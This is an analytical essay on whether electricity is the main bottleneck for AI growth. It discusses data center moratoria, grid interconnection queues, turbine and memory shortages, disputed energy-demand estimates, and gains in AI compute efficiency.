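Tabarrok (2026), Cowen's co-blogger, argues in *Data Centers and the Open Access Order* that voters shouldn't decide whether a data center gets built. He thinks anyone who buys land from a willing seller, contracts for electricity and follows the same rules as everyone else should be free to build. To people who say that communities deserve more of a say, he answers that nobody voted on the local bakery. Companies now have to bargain with whoever can veto a project, he says, and they offer school donations and soccer fields to get permission. He compares this to how most societies worked for most of history, when large-scale business required political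 connections. He opposes special tax breaks for data centers for the same reason.

The comparison works well for land and labor, but less well for electricity. Data centers in PJM have raised their neighbors' electricity bills, which a bakery doesn't do. Tabarrok could reply that a general rule would solve this, such as making every very large customer pay for the grid upgrades it needs, whether it runs AI models or smelts aluminum. Zoning is a harder problem because it is itself one of the rules. If the land isn't zoned for a data center, the company is asking the community to change a rule, and it's difficult to see who else should decide that.

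PJM lost more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2023 and 2025, and Truth on the Market argues that banning data centers does nothing to replace it. A moratorium can still be useful if regulators spend it studying how data centers affect the grid and the water supply, as Texas says it will.

Cowen has apparently not written about the moratoria, and Tabarrok's argument shouldn't be taken as his. Cowen is generally more relaxed than Tabarrok about local opposition. He told Klein that he was a NIMBY (someone who opposes new building in a particular place, from "not in my backyard") for central Paris. In his interview with Lindsey, he said he would prefer more building but expected the struggle over it to go on forever. He thought America could tolerate that struggle better than any other country because people and companies can go somewhere else. Texas and Florida, for example,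 grew when California made building difficult.

He also predicted in that interview that opposition to building would spread to Houston and Dallas. The Texas pause suggests that he was right about the direction, but it weakens his more comforting argument that one state's ban matters little because data centers can move more easily than people and other states are competing for them. If Texas stops competing, some data centers may have to go abroad.

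## Is electricity in fact what holds AI back?

Electricity does hold AI back in 2026, mainly because connecting a data center to the grid takes so long. Chips are also scarce. When a company says it can't get enough power, the cause may be a shortage of power plants or, where there are enough plants, a long wait to connect to the grid. The company may also have its approvals but be waiting for equipment, such as transformers (which change the voltage of electricity) or gas turbines (which drive the generators in many gas-fired plants).

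The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50%. In its latest World Energy Outlook, the agency expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A small number of very large sites could account for most of the increase. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If they all ran at full load all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours.

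### Does the US have enough power plants?

In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, Krugman argues that the US has nowhere near enough generating capacity for the data centers that companies are building. His main example is Elon Musk's xAI, which installed 35 gas turbines at its Memphis data center and at first ran them without permits. Krugman thinks Musk did this because the grid had no power to spare. He worries that AI companies will stop investing once they realize they can't power their data centers, and that this could cause a recession.

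Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the same data center but attributes the problem to its grid connection. In 2024 the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of turbines. It planned to switch to grid power after the transmission upgrades and keep the turbines for emergencies. That plan makes sense only if the grid had the electricity and the local equipment couldn't deliver it, so Memphis supports the Works in Progress argument better than Krugman's.

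Whether the US as a whole has enough power plants depends on the hour. Utilities build for the hottest and coldest days, and many plants sit idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the country could add 76 gigawatts of demand without new plants if the new customers cut their electricity use by 0.25% over the year, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours or running at half power for 44. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that AI will probably need 50 to 75 gigawatts over five years, so the spare capacity would be about enough.

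Data centers should find this worthwhile. A month has about 730 hours, so a data center that opened one month sooner would gain as much running time as it would lose in 33 years of interruptions. It could also keep running on batteries during them. Works in Progress gives a price of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, so batteries for a 1-gigawatt campus would cost $1.3 billion, about 3% of the cost of the campus.

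Ball says few data centers have taken part in such schemes because utilities usually offer cheaper electricity in return, which is worth little to an AI data center. He would offer a faster connection to the grid instead.

But the 76 gigawatts are spare generation across large regions, and the lines to a particular site may still be full. Some regions also lack enough plants for peak hours. In 2025 PJM couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, and the main Texas grid, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. So Krugman is right about some regions if data centers run at full power even on the days of the year when the grid is most strained.

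### Why does it take so long to connect?

Before a power plant or a large customer joins the grid, the grid operator simulates how electricity would flow at peak demand. If the new connection would overload a line or a transformer, the operator estimates the cost of an upgrade. If the developer then decides to go ahead, the utility still has to build the upgrade.

Works in Progress blames the delays on how operators run the queue. Joining costs almost nothing and requests are handled first come, first served, so developers apply for projects that have no customers yet, or apply in several places for the same project. They eventually withdrew 72% of the requests they had made since 2000, and each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of other projects. For example, if project A was going to pay for a new line and drops out, the operator may have to study project B again without the line. One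 242-megawatt wind project was already operating when a new study raised its upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million.

The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Slow connections can therefore also cause a shortage of generation. According to Works in Progress, PJM's 2025 capacity auction cost $14.7 billion and would have cost 63% less if just 30% of the renewable projects that had waited at least five years had been connected.

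These waiting times are for power plants, but data centers wait in a separate queue. Works in Progress gives the size of that queue but not the wait. Data centers totaling 143.5 gigawatts were trying to connect in Texas in October 2025, compared with a record demand of 85.9 gigawatts for the whole grid. If developers withdrew 72% of those requests too, about 40 gigawatts would remain, nearly half the record demand. The true number could be much higher or lower, because there is no long history of data center withdrawals to base an estimate on.

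Works in Progress proposes letting developers bid for places in a small group that gets its studies done first. A developer knows better than the grid operator whether its project is likely to succeed, so speculative projects would tend to bid less. In an auction for large customers, AI companies would also get ahead of most factories because they can pay more.

The other proposal is to connect projects before the upgrades are finished, if they agree to disconnect at peak times. Texas already does this for power plants, and Works in Progress credits this with much of the Texas queue's speed. In other regions, developers of 87% of the capacity choose to wait for full service, because a plant that might have to disconnect can't collect payments for being available at peak demand.

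Neither change depends on NEPA or any other environmental law. State commissions and the federal energy regulator chose the rules that created the queue, and they could choose others. Permitting matters when the study finds that the grid needs a new line. In a survey of power developers, transmission construction was the top cause of delay.

### Turbines, transformers and memory chips

Grid delays are limiting the growth of data centers, but so are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the last stage of making a chip), according to the IEA's November 2026 Outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a gas turbine around five. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) put the wait for turbines at more than six years.

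Some companies try to avoid the queue by building their own gas plants, but this makes the turbine shortage worse. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs, while a campus on the grid can share backup capacity with other customers. The agency still expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, mostly in the US.

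Ball supports deregulation but doesn't expect it to end the equipment shortages within the next few years. If the government approved twice as many gas plants but factories shipped the same number of turbines, the wait for a turbine would get longer.

Faster permits would do more for solar, wind and batteries, which don't need gas turbines. Solar, wind and batteries made up 93% of the capacity the US was adding in 2025, according to Lovins. He also complains that new federal rules were holding up renewable and storage projects with more total capacity than all existing US power plants. Many of those projects would probably have dropped out anyway, but an administration that wants more electricity for AI soon still has a strong reason to approve them. Krugman similarly accused President Trump of promising American dominance in AI while trying to block the kind of power plant the country was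 mostly building.

Easier permitting won't end the shortage of memory chips, which the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts think that factories can make enough memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until then. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from nearly four months' supply to about three weeks'. If electricity were the only thing in short supply, AI chips would pile up unused and memory prices would fall.

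Worldwide, electricity doesn't look like the sole constraint on AI. Another gigawatt of connected power would be of limited use without chips to run on it, and more chips would need more power. But at a site that already has its chips, electricity can still be the only thing missing.

### How much power will AI need?

In *AI Electricity use* (2026), the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q, thinks AI uses little electricity and will continue to. He starts with the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 on the data centers that answer its users' questions. He assumes that a quarter of this, $2 billion, paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That buys 20 terawatt-hours, about 0.5% of US demand. He doubles this to 1% to cover the rest of the country's generative AI. With growth of 15% a year, it would reach 2% by 2030.

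Quiggin's figure for 2025 is reasonable. Lovins says data centers use 4% to 5% of US electricity, about a quarter of it for AI, which also comes to about 1%. But Quiggin may be right partly because his errors cancel out. Electricity is only about 8% of the yearly cost of the 1-gigawatt campus discussed earlier, and using 8% instead of 25% would cut his estimate for OpenAI to 6.4 terawatt-hours.

On the other hand, Quiggin leaves out the electricity for training new models. When a reader objected, he replied that companies train models in order to expand, and that adding new information to an existing model takes only a web crawl. The reader correctly answered that a crawl doesn't change what the model has learned, so the company has to train it again. Doubling OpenAI's figure may also give too low an estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's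 AI computing power is used outside the top labs, although some of that runs things like recommendation systems, which Quiggin wasn't trying to count.

The 15% growth rate is much harder to defend. OpenAI tripled its data-center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025. If AI's electricity use kept growing at that rate, it would equal 7.6% of today's US demand by 2030. If it tripled instead, as the IEA projects for AI-focused data centers, it would equal 3%.

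Quiggin also argues that AI companies can't grow enough to justify their share prices. He estimates they would need to spend about 50 times what OpenAI spends now, and that this would take extra electricity equal to 50% of US demand, which he calls "utterly impossible". But 50 times OpenAI's 20 terawatt-hours is 25% of US demand. He seems to have multiplied a figure he had already doubled. If electricity is 8% of costs, the extra electricity falls to 8% of US demand, which is less than the 12% the Department of Energy thought all data centers might use by 2028.

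He doubted that customers would ever pay for so much AI. MacCarthy (2026) has since reported, in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, that Anthropic's revenue from AI services was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier.

A data center in Virginia can't use a spare power plant in Oregon, so even a correct national percentage wouldn't show whether electricity is a bottleneck. Quiggin accepts that data centers cause problems where they cluster, but thinks those problems are fixable.

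Lovins and MacCarthy expect overbuilding. In 1999, Lovins recalls, American coal companies predicted that computers and the internet would use half the country's electricity by 2020. Many people believed it, and companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. He thought AI could lead to a similar mistake costing hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because its technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. His warning about forecasts still stands, but he wrote in May 2025, when he could say that AI had barely affected national electricity use, and growth has been much faster since.

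MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage of data centers now but predicts a glut later, as happened with railroads and internet cables. He quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that demand for data-center capacity will be 56 gigawatts in 2027, against a supply of 51, and 86 gigawatts in 2028, against a supply of 68. The shortfall would grow from 9% of demand to 21%. A glut could still follow, but his figures don't show when it would begin.

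Fear of a glut could also prolong the shortage. A turbine maker has little reason to build another factory if it expects orders to collapse soon after the factory opens.

### Has the shortage slowed AI down?

AI's computing power is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A lack of electricity may partly explain the slowdown, but so may the memory shortage.

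Chips that have been sold may still lack power, so sales alone can't rule out an electricity limit. But the IEA, which tracks large AI data centers by satellite, found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which means it more than doubled each year. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so power capacity doesn't have to grow as fast as computing power.

Companies are also getting more out of their computing power. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch attributes the gain largely to newer chips and expects growth to slow.

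AI models have improved faster even as power became harder to get. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Better methods explain much of this progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

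Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time.

Training a model with 10^26 operations takes surprisingly little electricity. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the training would use about 97 gigawatt-hours. A 1-gigawatt campus uses that much in four days. Spread over 100 days, the training would need about 40 megawatts.

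A shortage of power would still slow research. Companies run many experiments before they train the model they release, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a company can give its researchers priority for the electricity it has, and better methods let them do more with it.

Use of AI is harder to protect from a power shortage than training is, because a company trains a model once but has to run it for every customer. Efficiency helps here too, since the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But customers are moving to video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A company short of power would probably raise prices or limit use before it stopped work on its next model. It couldn't do this indefinitely, because customers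 help pay for the research.

Cowen lists energy among several weak factors and usually stresses people and institutions more. For now, though, the supply of chips and connected power is holding back AI use more than people's reluctance is, because customers want more capacity than data centers can supply. If reluctance were already the main limit, data centers would have capacity to spare.

Cowen could answer that the demand for electricity comes from the quickest adopters, especially programmers, and that hospitals and universities will adopt AI slowly however much electricity there is. He may be right, but then demand should grow more slowly too, and utilities would have time to catch up. A lasting power shortage would be more likely if institutions adopted AI faster than he expects.

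Economic growth from AI may not need much extra energy either. The IEA estimates that this growth would raise the world's energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of it would be in services that use little energy. The estimate fits Cowen's modest forecast for growth, in which energy plays a small part. But it doesn't test his claim that energy would stop the world economy from tripling in a decade, because tripling would require far more building and manufacturing than the IEA assumes.
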